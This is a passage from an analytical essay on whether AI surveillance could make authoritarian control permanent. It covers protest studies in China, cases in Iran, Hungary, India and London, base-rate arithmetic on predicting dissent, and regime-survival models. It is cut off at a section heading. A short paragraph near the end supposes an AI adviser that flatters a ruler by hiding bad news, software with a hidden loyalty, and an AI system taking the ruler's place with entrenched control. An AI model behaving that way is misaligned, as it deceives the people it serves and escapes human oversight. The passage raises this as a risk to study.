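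Police forces also hired fewer people after buying face recognition. Prefectures that bought one standard deviation more of it hired about six fewer recruits the following year, compared with an average of 59, and the share of desk jobs among recruits rose by four or five percentage points. These are correlations, and the fall in hiring is statistically weak. If the fall is real, there will be fewer officers on the street who could refuse an order to attack a crowd, and more at desks analysing footage.

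The purchases may also help the technology spread. Companies that won a police contract after local unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of nearly half, and some were for commercial customers. They also became about three times as likely to start exporting. Unrest in one Chinese city could therefore help fund products that police elsewhere later buy.

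### Cameras and the location of protests

*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a 2026 conference paper for the American Sociological Association, used image recognition to find surveillance cameras in 8.2 million street photographs from 577,637 places in China. It then compared the cameras' locations with those of 136,330 protests, and with records of which cities had bought face recognition.

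Cities with more face recognition had fewer protests, and the difference was largest where cameras were densest. Cities that simply had more cameras did not reliably have fewer protests. Within a city, protests were less common within 200 metres of the most heavily watched spots. Some protests appeared to have moved to places 200 to 400 metres away, and the study found no effect beyond 400 metres.

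A visible camera seems to make people protest somewhere else nearby, while face recognition may let police find the organisers before a crowd forms. Even a short move can weaken a protest. Workers who gather 300 metres from a factory gate may not block the lorries, and officials in a government building may not hear a crowd in a side street.

These findings are associations. A city that spends heavily on face recognition may also have more police or a more cautious mayor, and police may put cameras where they expect trouble, which would hide some of the cameras' effect. Both this study and *AI-tocracy* found that cameras do little without software to identify people, which makes that conclusion more credible. But both cover the same country and rely on similar purchasing records, so they could share errors. Face recognition may also do less to prevent protest where courts would release organisers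 than where police can detain them with little legal difficulty.

Both studies also count events rather than the people who take part. A government could prevent many small protests about wages or land and still face a huge one.

### China's White Paper protests

In October 2022 somebody hung banners on a Beijing bridge denouncing China's leader and the country's pandemic controls. A month later people protested in several cities, many holding blank sheets of paper, which expressed dissent without a forbidden word. Cameras, face recognition and compulsory health codes did not prevent the protests, and the misuse of red codes against bank depositors in Henan had added to public anger.

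Surveillance was more useful to the police after the protests than before them. The New York Times reported that one man wore a balaclava and goggles to a Beijing protest and changed his jacket to shake off plainclothes officers. The police called him the next day and said his phone had been in the area. Twenty minutes later, three officers were at his door, although he had not told them where he lived.

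On 7 December the government dropped many of its pandemic controls, while police continued to detain or pressure some of the protesters. Anastasopoulos and Lian use the term "threshold whiplash" for such swings, in which officials tighten a system until it causes a backlash, then loosen it abruptly. The protests probably hastened the change, but the controls were also damaging the economy and becoming harder to administer. The case is therefore weak evidence that errors in surveillance software forced the government to retreat. It does show that a crowd can win a concession even when its members can still be arrested.

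### Iran's hijab cameras

Iran's government responded to the "Woman, Life, Freedom" protests of 2022 by using street cameras with AI to detect women who broke the compulsory dress code. Police texted warnings to the owners of cars in which women had uncovered their hair, and impounded some of the cars. So many women continued to go out without a headscarf that these penalties did not restore obedience.

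In January 2026 millions of people protested across all 31 of Iran's provinces, in what Anastasopoulos and Lian describe as the largest protests since the 1979 revolution. The government used live ammunition and brought in foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. Surveillance did not prevent the uprising, and the government survived through mass killing rather than by deterring people from protesting. Surveillance cameras may still have helped security forces find participants later.

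### Budapest Pride

Hungary's parliament passed a law in March 2025 that allowed police to ban Pride marches and use face recognition to identify anyone who attended. Attendees could be fined up to 200,000 forints, about €500. Police banned the Budapest march, but the city's mayor declared it a municipal event. It took place on 28 June and was the largest Pride march in Hungary's history, with well over 100,000 people by the organisers' estimate.

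The threat of identification did not keep people away, and it may have drawn some who wanted to defy the ban. In July the police announced that they would not pursue those who had attended, and prosecutors later charged the mayor instead. The government probably did not want to fine 100,000 people with an election due the following spring. A shortage of staff seems a less likely reason, because authorities already automate fines for speeding. A large crowd can give its members this political protection only if the government cares what they and their families think.

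### Delhi and London

In May 2026 India's authorities cancelled the results of the national entrance exam for medical students after discovering that somebody had leaked it. Around the same time, India's chief justice compared some unemployed young people to cockroaches. The Cockroach Janta Party began as a joke about this remark and became a protest movement. *In Modi's India, somebody is always watching* (Inzamam and Kar, 2026) describes tens of thousands of students gathering at Jantar Mantar, Delhi's main protest site, to demand the education minister's resignation.

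The police filmed the protesters from a permanent tower, drones and street cameras. A van with eight cameras compared people's faces with police databases as they passed. William Tharien, a 19-year-old student, told Inzamam and Kar that he "always felt watched", but he still went to the protests regularly. He said he had seen police detain students at a metro station after recognising their bags or masks from footage. The protests lasted for weeks, and officers used tear gas, pellet guns, electric shock devices and long bamboo sticks to disperse the crowds.

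Roy's *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests* reports that the police told India's Supreme Court they had used face recognition only to find people with criminal records, and had identified 2,873 of them between 20 and 26 July. The police then investigated whether these people had taken part in violence at the protests, and increased their monitoring of social media, according to Open Magazine's *Delhi Police identifies 2,873 people with criminal records at student protest sites*. A search for people with criminal records can therefore lead to an investigation of people who attended a protest.

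At least 25 of the 2,873 people the software identified in the crowd were already in jail, according to Outlook India's *Jantar Mantar Protest* (2026). If the jail records are right, those 25 matches were false. The true number is probably higher, because a false match with someone who is free is much harder to notice. Suppose one in 20 people in the database was in jail, and false matches fell evenly on everyone in it. Then 25 false matches with prisoners would imply about 500 false matches overall, or 17 per cent of the total. The one in 20 is a guess, so this only illustrates how far the real figure could exceed 25.

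A. A. Rahim, a member of parliament, asked the Supreme Court to declare such surveillance of peaceful gatherings unconstitutional. His petition alleges that the police earlier said the technology was for tracing missing people and identifying the dead (The Pioneer's *Plea in SC against Delhi Police's facial recognition usage* (2026)). In August the court asked the government and the police to respond (Hindustan Times' *SC to test legality of Delhi Police use of facial recognition* (2026)).

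Police in London planned to use live face recognition around protests on 16 May 2026. Big Brother Watch (2026) predicted that it would "put many people off expressing their views", but offered no evidence. Turnout could not show whether the prediction was right, because nobody knows how many people would have come without face recognition. A better test would be to compare many similar marches, some with face recognition and some without, and ask people who stayed away why.

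Police can most easily arrest protesters afterwards when there are few of them. In 2019 Nikolay Glukhin staged a one-man demonstration on the Moscow metro, and the metro's surveillance system identified him. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that Russia had violated his privacy, but by then Russia had stopped recognising the court. Police who can find a lone demonstrator can punish him to deter others, at far less political risk than fining 100,000 people.

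### The calibration dilemma

Governments often want to find organisers before they organise anything. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that this creates a "calibration dilemma", because officials have to choose the risk score at which they act. As in a face search, if they set a lower threshold, they catch more of the people they are looking for but also more innocent people, who may then turn against the government.

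Their argument depends on how rare organisers are. Suppose 100 people in a city of a million are organising protests. A test has 99 per cent *sensitivity*, meaning it flags 99 per cent of the organisers, and 99 per cent *specificity*, meaning it clears 99 per cent of everyone else. It flags 99 organisers, but also 1 per cent of the other 999,900 people, or 9,999. Only about one flagged person in 100 is an organiser.

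The same problem affects searches of a database that contains few of the people sought. Even flagging every organiser in the database would hardly help, because it would add only one organiser to a list of more than 10,000 names.

More evidence can change this arithmetic, although Anastasopoulos and Lian write that no amount of processing power can. Suppose the authority runs a second, equally accurate test on the people it has flagged, and the two tests' errors are independent. The second test keeps 98 of the 99 organisers and only about 100 of the 9,999 others, so about half the people left on the list are organisers. A third such test would leave 97 organisers and one other person.

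| Method | Organisers flagged, out of 100 | Others flagged | Share of flagged people who are organisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Two independent tests | 98 | 100 | 49% |
| Three independent tests | 97 | 1 | 99% |
| Two tests with shared errors | 98 | 1,080 | 8% |
| One stricter test | 50 | 100 | 33% |

The stricter test in the table has 50 per cent sensitivity and 99.99 per cent specificity. To spare nearly all the innocent people, the authority accepts missing half the organisers.

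Real tests often make the same errors. An organiser's flatmate sleeps at the same address, knows the same people and appears on the same cameras, so if a first test using video wrongly flags the flatmate, a second test using phone records may do so too. Journalists, lawyers and relatives also resemble organisers in most kinds of data. In the row with shared errors, a fifth of the wrongly flagged people resemble organisers in this way, and the second test flags half of them again. That adds about 1,000 people to the list, and the remaining four-fifths add 80.

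Two systems can also make the same mistakes because they share training data. If both learned from past arrests, they learned whom the police tend to arrest, which is not quite the same as who organises protests. Where officers have mostly arrested students from one minority, both systems may flag innocent members of that minority and miss an organiser who is a middle-aged accountant. A human reviewer who has already seen a system's output is not an independent check either.

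Checking everyone the single test flagged is more feasible than it seems. One official spending ten minutes on each person could check all 10,098 in less than a year, and automated dossiers on them would cost less than $1 million. The difficulty is that ten minutes or a dossier may not reveal who is organising a protest.

### Finding a known person and predicting dissent

The example's 1 per cent error rate is far too high for a modern face search. Police in Western Australia scanned 1,380,882 faces over five months, made 122 arrests and recorded nine incorrect alerts, according to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026), which summarises a report in The Guardian. At that rate, scanning a million people would produce about seven false alerts rather than 9,999.

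Civil Liberties Australia disputes how the police calculated their error rate. Officers act on alerts, and the nine errors are a larger share of the alerts than of all the faces scanned. Besides the arrests, police said the alerts led them to 146 registered sex offenders and to ten people whose welfare they wanted to check. If these groups don't overlap and there were no other alerts, about 3 per cent of the alerts were wrong. Even at that rate, an alert would be far more reliable than a prediction that is wrong 99 times in 100.

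Matching a face on camera to a stored photograph is easier than predicting dissent, because the person's identity is already fixed, while they may not yet have decided to dissent. Someone may join a protest because a friend calls that morning or because police beat a neighbour the night before, and no record from the previous week would contain either fact.

People also change their behaviour once they know what the system looks for, though they can change their slogans much more easily than their faces. If police treat a slogan as a warning sign, organisers stop using it, and the people who still do are increasingly those who never heard about the change. Anastasopoulos and Lian connect this with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes unreliable once somebody uses it as a target.

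The two tasks are less separate in practice than their argument implies. A government that cannot predict who will attend the first protest can film it, identify the people there and put them on a watchlist. Before the next protest, police only have to find the people on that list. They can visit them at home, detain them for a day or stop them at a railway station. Under Granovetter's model, removing a few dozen people who are willing to go first could be enough to prevent the protest. This could explain why face recognition is associated with fewer protests in Chinese cities even if nobody there can reliably predict dissent. It also implies that a spontaneous first protest is harder to prevent than a planned second one.

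### Why some rulers accept false alarms

The calibration dilemma restrains a ruler only if false alarms have serious consequences, so a government can tolerate more errors when the penalty is milder. If a police officer phones 10,000 people to say that the authorities are watching, the calls are unlikely to cause an uprising and may frighten the 99 organisers among them. Imprisoning the same 10,000 people would require cells and guards, and would anger their families.

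False alarms also weaken deterrence less than their number suggests. In the earlier model of compliance, the largest enforceable demand is (*p* − *q*)*F* + *c*. With the single test, the chance of catching an organiser, *p*, is 0.99, and the chance of punishing someone innocent, *q*, is 0.01. With the same penalty, *F*, and cost of evading, *c*, as before, the limit is 4,950, compared with 5,050 for a perfect test. Ninety-nine of every 100 people punished would be innocent, but each person could still greatly reduce their risk of punishment by not organising a protest.

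That calculation assumes that people know the true rates, but they judge those rates mostly from what happens to people around them. Someone with 300 acquaintances would know about three whom the government had punished for nothing, and might know no organisers. Punishment could then look almost random, and staying out of politics might seem to offer little safety. Anastasopoulos and Lian are therefore right that errors can breed resentment, but how much it matters depends on whether resentful people can vote, strike or win over soldiers.

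Some governments also have reasons to detain people widely, even if many of them aren't planning protests. If superiors will blame an official for failing to detect a protest in advance, but not for a wrongful detention, the official will set a low threshold for detaining people. A ruler who wants to frighten a whole minority may not care which of its members are organising anything.

Once protest becomes common, the government's main problem is the number of people it would have to punish, rather than false alarms. If 100,000 of the city's million people were protesting, the same test would flag 99,000 protesters and 9,000 others, so 92 per cent of the 108,000 people on the list would be protesters. Hungary's government chose not to fine a crowd of roughly that size, while Iran's government opened fire on a much larger one.

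## Whether losing these options makes control permanent

Iran's government survived the protests of January 2026, but a government that crushes one uprising can still fall to the next, or to its own generals. *Entrenched control* means rule by a person, group or institution that no longer faces a realistic prospect of removal or forced change. The argument that AI could bring it about has four premises:

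1. Regimes end through a limited number of channels, mainly revolts, coups, struggles over succession, defeat in war and economic failure.
2. Ordinary people's ability to hide, evade and refuse keeps some of those channels open.
3. AI takes that ability away.
4. Nothing replaces the channels that close, and the others are too weak to end the regime.

AI has not completely removed ordinary people's ability to hide, evade or refuse, since a careful person can still send an anonymous tip and some Russian conscripts still get across the border. Even if it did, whether control became permanent would depend on how much ordinary people contribute to the fall of regimes. The historical record suggests they usually contribute less than the people around the ruler do.

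### How dictators fall

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik examined dictators who lost power between 1946 and 2008. He left out those who died naturally or left through a constitutional process, such as an election or a hereditary succession. He could establish why 303 of the rest lost power.

| How the dictator lost power | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
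| Removal by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Resignation under public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik calls any removal by insiders a coup, whether or not the army took part. If surveillance had prevented every uprising and all public pressure, and nothing else had changed, 241 of the 303 dictators would still have fallen.

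But the effects of mass protest and military defection are hard to separate. In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu called a rally in Bucharest to condemn riots in another city. The crowd of about 100,000 demanded that he step down. He promised higher salaries, then ordered the security forces to disperse the crowd. Protests spread across the country, the army refused to keep using force, and within three days he was under arrest. The protesters needed the army to change sides, which it might not have done without them.

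Revolts also became more important after the start of Svolik's data. *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, by Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, extends his figures to 2012. It found that coups removed almost half of the autocrats who lost office in the 1960s and 1970s, but less than 10 per cent in the last decade studied. The share removed by revolts rose from 4 to 12 per cent after the Cold War. These percentages are lower than Svolik's partly because the totals include rulers who died in office or lost elections.

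Successful revolts are also much more likely than successful coups to give people some control over their government. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz report that democracy followed 45 per cent of the revolts and 10 per cent of the coups. Preventing revolts could therefore have little effect on how often rulers fall, but greatly reduce what ordinary people gain when a ruler does fall.

The fall of a ruler often leaves the regime in place. After Islamist extremists assassinated Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, in 1981, Hosni Mubarak, a member of the same inner circle, took over and governed by much the same rules. Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014), found that since the Second World War only about 45 per cent of leadership changes in autocracies had ended the regime. More than half of the regimes that did end gave way to another autocracy, as the Shah's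 did in Iran in 1979. People can therefore live under autocracy for generations, even as individual autocrats lose power.

### A simple model of survival

A regime's *hazard rate*, *h*, is the chance per year that it will end, given that it has lasted so far. If the rate stays constant, the chance of surviving for *t* years is

e^(−*ht*),

where e is about 2.718. The dataset that Geddes and colleagues compiled covers 280 autocratic regimes and 4,587 years of rule. Even if every one of those regimes had ended by 2010, the average hazard could not have been above about 6 per cent a year. A rate of 4 per cent is therefore a reasonable illustration, and it gives a regime a 14 per cent chance of lasting 50 years.

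Suppose coups account for 1.5 of the 4 percentage points, revolts for 1, and succession struggles, economic failure and war for 0.5 each. These figures are invented to illustrate how survival changes as channels close.

| Channels still open | Hazard per year | Chance of lasting 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 4% | 14% |
| All except revolt | 3% | 22% |
| Succession, economic failure and war | 1.5% | 47% |
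| Economic failure and war | 1% | 61% |
| War | 0.5% | 78% |
| War, at a fifth of its former rate | 0.1% | 95% |

Ending revolts makes a regime more durable but far from permanent. Even a regime with only a one in 1,000 chance of falling each year has just a 37 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years. To have a 95 per cent chance of lasting that long, its yearly chance of falling would have to be about one in 20,000.

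The channels affect one another, so subtracting only the risk of revolt may understate the effect of surveillance. Suppose a mass uprising occurs once every 20 years on average, and the army refuses to crush one in five. Revolt then ends the regime at a rate of 1 per cent a year. If surveillance halves the number of uprisings and machines halve the chance that the army refuses, the rate falls to a quarter of a per cent. Some coup plotters act only when a crowd has already weakened the ruler. If such plots account for half a percentage point of the annual hazard from coups, ending protest lowers the total annual hazard to 2.5 per cent and raises the regime's chance of lasting 50 years to 29 per cent.

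Removing one threat to a regime can also increase another. A ruler who no longer fears crowds may govern so badly that his generals become more likely to overthrow him. If that added half a percentage point to the yearly hazard from coups, a regime without revolts would have a total hazard of 3.5 per cent a year and a 17 per cent chance of lasting 50 years, barely more than before.

Nobody knows how far AI will lower the hazard, but even a small chance of a very large reduction makes a regime much more likely to last for a long time. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the hazard stays at 4 per cent a year and a 10 per cent chance that it falls to 0.1 per cent. The regime then has about an 11 per cent chance of lasting a century, and more than four-fifths of that comes from the unlikely case. Using the average hazard, 3.6 per cent, would give a chance of only about 3 per cent. Even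 someone who thinks AI will probably leave most regimes as fragile as they are now can therefore have good reason to worry about permanence.

### Closing the other channels

"The Totalitarian Threat", the economist Bryan Caplan's chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), examines how the main totalitarian regimes ended. Military defeat destroyed Nazi Germany. The Soviet Union and Maoist China changed because the leaders who eventually followed Stalin and Mao were less willing to rule as they had. Popular suffering did little to weaken either communist regime, and both were very secure even while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people.

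Caplan concluded that better surveillance was "unlikely to make totalitarianism last longer". He argued that a state could already keep a country afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, and that cameras would not expose officials who privately doubted the system as they rose through it. At least for the most brutal regimes, this is a strong objection to the claim that ordinary people's ability to hide, evade or refuse keeps regimes from becoming permanent. But the evidence is thin, since Caplan himself counts the whole collapse of the Soviet bloc as basically one observation.

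AI could protect a ruler from coups by insiders more effectively than Caplan expected, because there are so few insiders to screen. Suppose 20 of a country's 1,000 senior officials are disloyal, and a test catches 90 per cent of the disloyal and clears 90 per cent of the loyal. It flags 18 disloyal officials and 98 loyal ones. A ruler could demote all 116, which is far easier than detaining the 10,000 innocent people whom a more accurate test would flag in a city of a million.

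Svolik describes how a ruler can escape the threat of coups. Most dictators begin by sharing power with allies who could remove them. If the allies are unsure that a rebellion would succeed, they may let the ruler take a little more power, and after several steps they can no longer stop him. Surveillance would make rebellion look riskier at each step. But rulers who got this far have still lost power. For example, a foreign invasion ousted Saddam Hussein, an uprising overthrew Muammar Gaddafi, and a stroke ended Stalin's rule.

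A ruler who depends on surveillance also depends on whoever operates it. In 1979 the head of South Korea's intelligence agency, Kim Jae-gyu, shot and killed President Park Chung-hee. To remove this threat, a ruler would need a monitoring system that no official could switch off, falsify or turn against him, and forces that would obey him without their officers' consent.

*Succession.* Caplan feared technologies that would keep doubters out of power or keep the ruler alive, such as brain scans, genetic screening and life extension. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman describe a more direct way to make control last. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do essentially everything a person can. They argue that an institution run by AGI could store its goals digitally, copy them many times, correct errors in the copies and compare later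 versions with the original. It could then pursue the same goals for millions of years. A ruler's death would matter much less, because the software that commanded the army or chose the next officials would still follow his instructions.

Their claim is about what would be technically feasible, and it holds only if developers know how to give an AI system goals that it reliably keeps and the institution is strong enough to defeat every rival. Even if the instructions were perfectly preserved, the system would have to apply them to situations the ruler never imagined. If it applied them badly, it could ruin the regime it was supposed to protect.

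*War and economic failure.* A foreign army can remove a regime that has silenced its whole population. AI prevents this only if the regime becomes too strong to attack, no other state is willing to attack it, or no other state remains. Economic failure is less dangerous to a regime than it seems, since Stalin and Mao both stayed in power through famines. It is more dangerous when officials can see that other countries are richer, or when the ruler can no longer pay soldiers. A state with an automated economy might avoid both problems, because it could punish its people harshly without losing the output of frightened or starving workers.

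### When a state needs fewer people

People can lose control of their government without a coup or a dictator. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that governments and markets have served people's interests partly because they needed people to function. A state needs workers to produce goods, taxpayers to fund it, soldiers to defend it and officials to run it. As AI takes over those roles, the state loses a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content.

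Nobody has to intend this outcome. A company that replaces its staff with cheaper AI can undercut one that does not, and a government that relies on AI may outcompete one that insists on slower human decisions. Companies that grow rich this way can lobby for laws that suit them. Elections might continue, but voters would have less bargaining power between elections.

Suppose taxes on workers' wages and spending supply 70 per cent of a state's revenue. If a tenth of the workforce goes on strike, the state loses about 7 per cent of its revenue for as long as the strike lasts. If workers' share falls to 5 per cent because taxes on AI companies' profits supply the rest, the same strike costs the state half a per cent of its revenue. Even if the strikers are just as angry and well organised, the government can wait much longer before it has to negotiate.

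Oil-rich states give a rough idea of what might follow. Several Gulf monarchies fund themselves mainly from oil and gas, support their citizens generously and give them little power to remove their rulers. Norway also became rich from oil but remained a democracy. It had established parliamentary government decades before it discovered its large offshore fields in 1969. The comparison is imperfect because all these states still need workers and taxpayers in the rest of the economy, but it suggests that the rights people have before the wealth arrives make a large difference.

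Pensioners are another reason to doubt that economic usefulness alone decides how governments treat people. Most no longer work, yet governments in rich democracies spend heavily on them because they vote and because younger people expect to grow old. Governments could support people in the same way if most stopped working. But pensioners' votes count because courts, officials and soldiers enforce election results, and because a government that cancelled an election would face strikes and protests by people whose work it needs. It is unclear how secure voting rights would be if hardly anyone's work were needed.

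### Whether surveillance or automation comes first

If surveillance becomes effective while labour is still valuable, people can damage an oppressive government by working badly or leaving. But acting together is difficult, because police can find strike organisers early and employers can see who slowed down first. People could then miss the period when their work might win them lasting protections, such as a share in the ownership of AI companies or stronger limits on executive power. Once the government no longer needed their work, they would have no means to demand those protections.

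If labour loses its value first, people can still meet privately and organise, but their strikes achieve little, so they have to rely on votes, courts, sabotage or revolt. That is a poor position in a dictatorship, but in a working democracy it may be safer than losing privacy first, because voters who can organise without fear have time to notice what is happening and pass laws about it.

Surveillance seems to be advancing faster than the replacement of human workers. Police and companies already use face recognition, number-plate readers and purchased phone data in countries whose governments still depend mainly on taxes from workers and consumers. Both changes will be gradual, though, and a country could have excellent surveillance in its capital while its farms and hospitals still needed people.

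Democracies are building some of these tools too. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems in six countries, including Flock's plate readers in the United States, live face recognition vans in Britain and the Sfera system in Russia. They found that systems in both democracies and autocracies had features that help authoritarian control, such as police use of administrative data and human checks that staff do not carry out properly. Where several agencies and companies share a system, each can blame the others for misuse, so the system may become hard to remove. Six well-documented cases cannot show how common these problems are, but they suggest that a future leader with authoritarian aims might inherit much of the necessary equipment.

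Such a leader might not need many active supporters. *The easiest pathway to control is through executive power* argues that someone already in office mostly needs potential opponents to do nothing. If each step is ambiguous enough, a subordinate who resists takes a large personal risk for an uncertain benefit. The essay also warns against assuming that rich or stable countries are safe. Argentina was among the richest countries before its series of coups, and Chile was a stable democracy until 1973.

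### Rival states, emigration and access to AI

Caplan argued that the existence of freer countries is the most important protection against permanent totalitarianism. Officials in a closed society eventually notice that people elsewhere are richer and happier, and some lose faith in their own system. A regime can cut its officials off from the outside world, but it then loses access to foreign ideas and falls behind its rivals. He estimated a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within 1,000 years and last at least another 1,000. He lowered this to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not decrease, and raised it to 25 per cent if only one remained. He admitted that these numbers involved guesswork.

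80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* reaches a similar conclusion. A regime would have to dominate much of the world, then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance and social change, which the article calls a "tall order".

AI could weaken the protection that rivals provide. A closed country with capable AI scientists might keep inventing things without letting its officials travel or read foreign journals, although its rivals would have AI scientists too. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that a breakthrough in AI could let one country or bloc subjugate the rest. Caplan replied that modern communications made it highly implausible that the leader could keep its monopoly long enough. That reply is weaker if AI can speed up its own development, because a lead of a few months might then be decisive.

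Permanent control of one country is much more likely than permanent control of every country. If 20 regimes each had a 95 per cent chance of lasting 50 years, and their fates were independent, the chance that all 20 would last would be 36 per cent. In practice, their fates are rarely independent. In 1989 the fall of one communist government in Europe encouraged people in other countries to challenge theirs, but allied dictatorships could also help one another survive by sharing surveillance tools.

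People can also leave one government for another, as long as the world has more than one. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* argues that nobody could "vote with their feet" against a government that ruled the whole world. In the summer and autumn of 1989, tens of thousands of East Germans left through Hungary and Czechoslovakia while protests grew at home, and in November the government opened the Berlin Wall. East Germany had one of the most intensive surveillance systems in history, with about 90,000 full-time secret police staff, but it still needed the doctors, engineers and factory workers who were leaving.

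Emigration would restrain a government much less if AI did the work of the people who left. By Hirschman's reasoning, departures change a government's conduct only when they harm it, and a ruler with an automated economy might be glad to see discontented people go. Countries that no longer needed foreign workers would also have less reason to admit them. Emigration could still rescue the people who managed to leave, which is a good reason to preserve it even if it stopped improving conditions for those who stayed.

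Wider access to AI might help people resist, as earlier technologies did. Caplan mentions the fax machines and photocopiers that helped people behind the Iron Curtain organise and learn about the outside world. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz think social media has made large revolts easier to coordinate but has also let dictators track their opponents. AI could translate forbidden books, find corruption in public accounts or help a small group plan a campaign. But a government with more computers, more data and control of the network would usually gain more from the same model than its opponents. Wider access seems more useful for stopping any one company or ministry from getting far ahead of the others.

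Reliance on AI could also bring a ruler down in a new way. Frightened subordinates have long hidden bad news from dictators, and Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. An AI adviser that learned to please its user could keep bad news from a ruler on a larger scale. A flaw in the software, a hidden loyalty or a breakdown in its supply of chips could also disable the system the whole regime relied on. Ordinary people would not necessarily regain control if the ruler fell. The software's developers or the AI system itself could take the ruler's place, and their control might be just as entrenched.

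### Laws that nobody can safely break

Control can also become entrenched one law at a time, even in a country that still holds elections. The legal scholar Bart Custers argues in *The right to break the law?* (2023) that some disobedience is necessary because it helps lawmakers and judges notice when a rule has become unfair. He compares it with genetic mutation, which usually doesn't help a species but provides the variation it needs to adapt when its surroundings change. If technology caught every offence, or made offences impossible, lawmakers and judges would lose this way of noticing unfair rules.

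Custers gives blasphemy laws as one example. Many Western countries stopped enforcing them in the 1970s and 1980s, and many of those countries later repealed them. In apartheid South Africa and the segregated United States, the law gave the people it harmed little or no say in changing it. Custers argues that some disobedience is often needed before such people can get their complaints onto the political agenda.

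The security researcher Bruce Schneier and the legal scholar Jonathon Penney apply a similar argument to AI in *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress* (2026). They describe how society condemned and banned same-sex relationships and recreational marijuana, then came to accept them while they were still illegal, and finally legalized them. In the middle stage, people had to break the law for others to see that the conduct was acceptable. Schneier and Penney fear that AI surveillance would scare people out of experimenting in this way, in private as well as in public.

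Suppose 3 per cent of adults live in a kind of relationship that the law forbids and tell their friends, and each person knows 100 adults well. About 95 per cent of people would then know at least one such person. If surveillance reduced the share to 0.1 per cent, only about 10 per cent would, and most voters would have to judge the law from what its supporters told them.

But people have won many reforms without breaking the law they opposed. Campaigners against the death penalty in Britain argued in public, citing cases such as that of Timothy Evans, whom the state hanged in 1950 for a murder that another man almost certainly committed, and Parliament suspended hanging for murder in 1965. In 1893 New Zealand became the first self-governing country to let women vote in national elections, after nearly 32,000 women signed a petition. Governments also revise laws routinely. The Netherlands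 amends its existing laws every five years on average, according to a figure that Custers cites.

Law-breaking matters most when a law forbids private conduct that people wrongly believe is harmful. Everyone could see what hanging involved, but few people could see how an ordinary gay couple lived while the couple had to hide it. In Ireland, law-breaking and open argument worked together. David Norris, an openly gay campaigner and senator, challenged the country's ban on sex between men, although nobody had prosecuted him under it. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in his favour in 1988, Ireland changed the law in 1993, and voters approved same-sex marriage by referendum in 2015. Open argument won these reforms, but weak enforcement had made it safer for Norris and others to argue openly as gay men.

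Strict enforcement can speed up reform. President Ulysses Grant said in 1869 that it was the most effective way to get a bad law repealed. A law that police apply only to unpopular people can survive for decades because most voters never feel its effects. Iowa's senate voted in 2018 to ban traffic cameras, and supporters of the ban argued that drivers should have "a sporting chance" of getting away with an offence. Drivers are a majority, however. If a law punishes 3 per cent of the population, perfect enforcement may make those people miserable without getting it repealed.

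Prosecutions also give courts a chance to strike down bad laws. In 1998 police in Texas arrested John Lawrence and Tyron Garner for having sex in Lawrence's home, and in 2003 the US Supreme Court used their case to overturn laws against gay sex across the country. A system that detected every offence could bring more such cases to court, but one that prevented offences would bring none. AI that blocks a payment, a message or a journey may therefore do more to preserve a bad law than AI that issues a fine.

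Seeing how different laws work elsewhere can partly replace what people learn from law-breaking at home. Dutch authorities have tolerated small sales of cannabis since the 1970s, and Colorado and Washington legalised recreational marijuana in 2012, so voters in other places could look at the results. This works only while governments differ and people can learn about life under other laws. A parliament can still repeal a law that everyone obeys, as Custers accepts. Perfect enforcement would make a bad law permanent mainly where the people it harmed had no vote or were too afraid to describe the harm publicly.

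## Limits on surveillance and their costs

A parliament that can repeal an unjust law can also order the police to take down the cameras that enforce it. If governments rarely remove surveillance systems, one bought to catch car thieves will still be there when a leader with authoritarian aims takes office.

### The ratchet effect

Karpa and Rochlitz (2024), in *Authoritarian Surveillance and Public Support for Digital Governance Solutions*, conjecture that a working surveillance system could act as a ratchet in countries that swing between more and less authoritarian government. It could let such a country move to harsher rule and then prevent it from becoming democratic again. They include Turkey, Hungary and the United States among these countries. Their experiment does not test the conjecture.

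The experiment, run in autumn 2022, measured public approval of a government platform that would make dealing with officials easier, but would also combine citizens' data with camera footage to "find and prosecute those who violate law and order". Some people heard only that description. Others also heard that the system could ban someone from public transport for breaking a playground bench, for joining an unauthorised protest, or for either. The Russian part of the study had 2,462 respondents.

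| Offence mentioned | Approval in Russia |
|---|---|
| None | 70.1% |
| Breaking a bench | 67.3% |
| Joining an unauthorised protest | 45.9% |
| Both | 59.6% |

Mentioning protest also reduced approval in Estonia, Germany and Turkey. In the United States, approval was only 45.9 per cent to begin with, and the drop was too small to be statistically significant. Karpa reports in *We Asked Americans About Government Surveillance in 2022. Now It's Happening* that about 41 per cent of Americans who heard about protest approved. The figure was 33 per cent among those under 30 and 51 per cent among those over 60.

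In Russia, adding the example of the broken bench restored more than half of the support that the protest example had lost. A government may therefore be able to reduce opposition by talking about ordinary crime. But people's answers about an imaginary system may not predict what they would do about a real one, and Russians surveyed by phone in October 2022 had reason to be careful about what they told a stranger.

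Karpa argues that surveillance is already growing in ways that are hard to reverse in the United States, where Congress gave ICE $75 billion to spend by September 2029 and agencies have copied personal data that nobody can "un-collect". A later Congress could cancel unspent money but would find the copied data much harder to recover.

### American towns that dropped Flock

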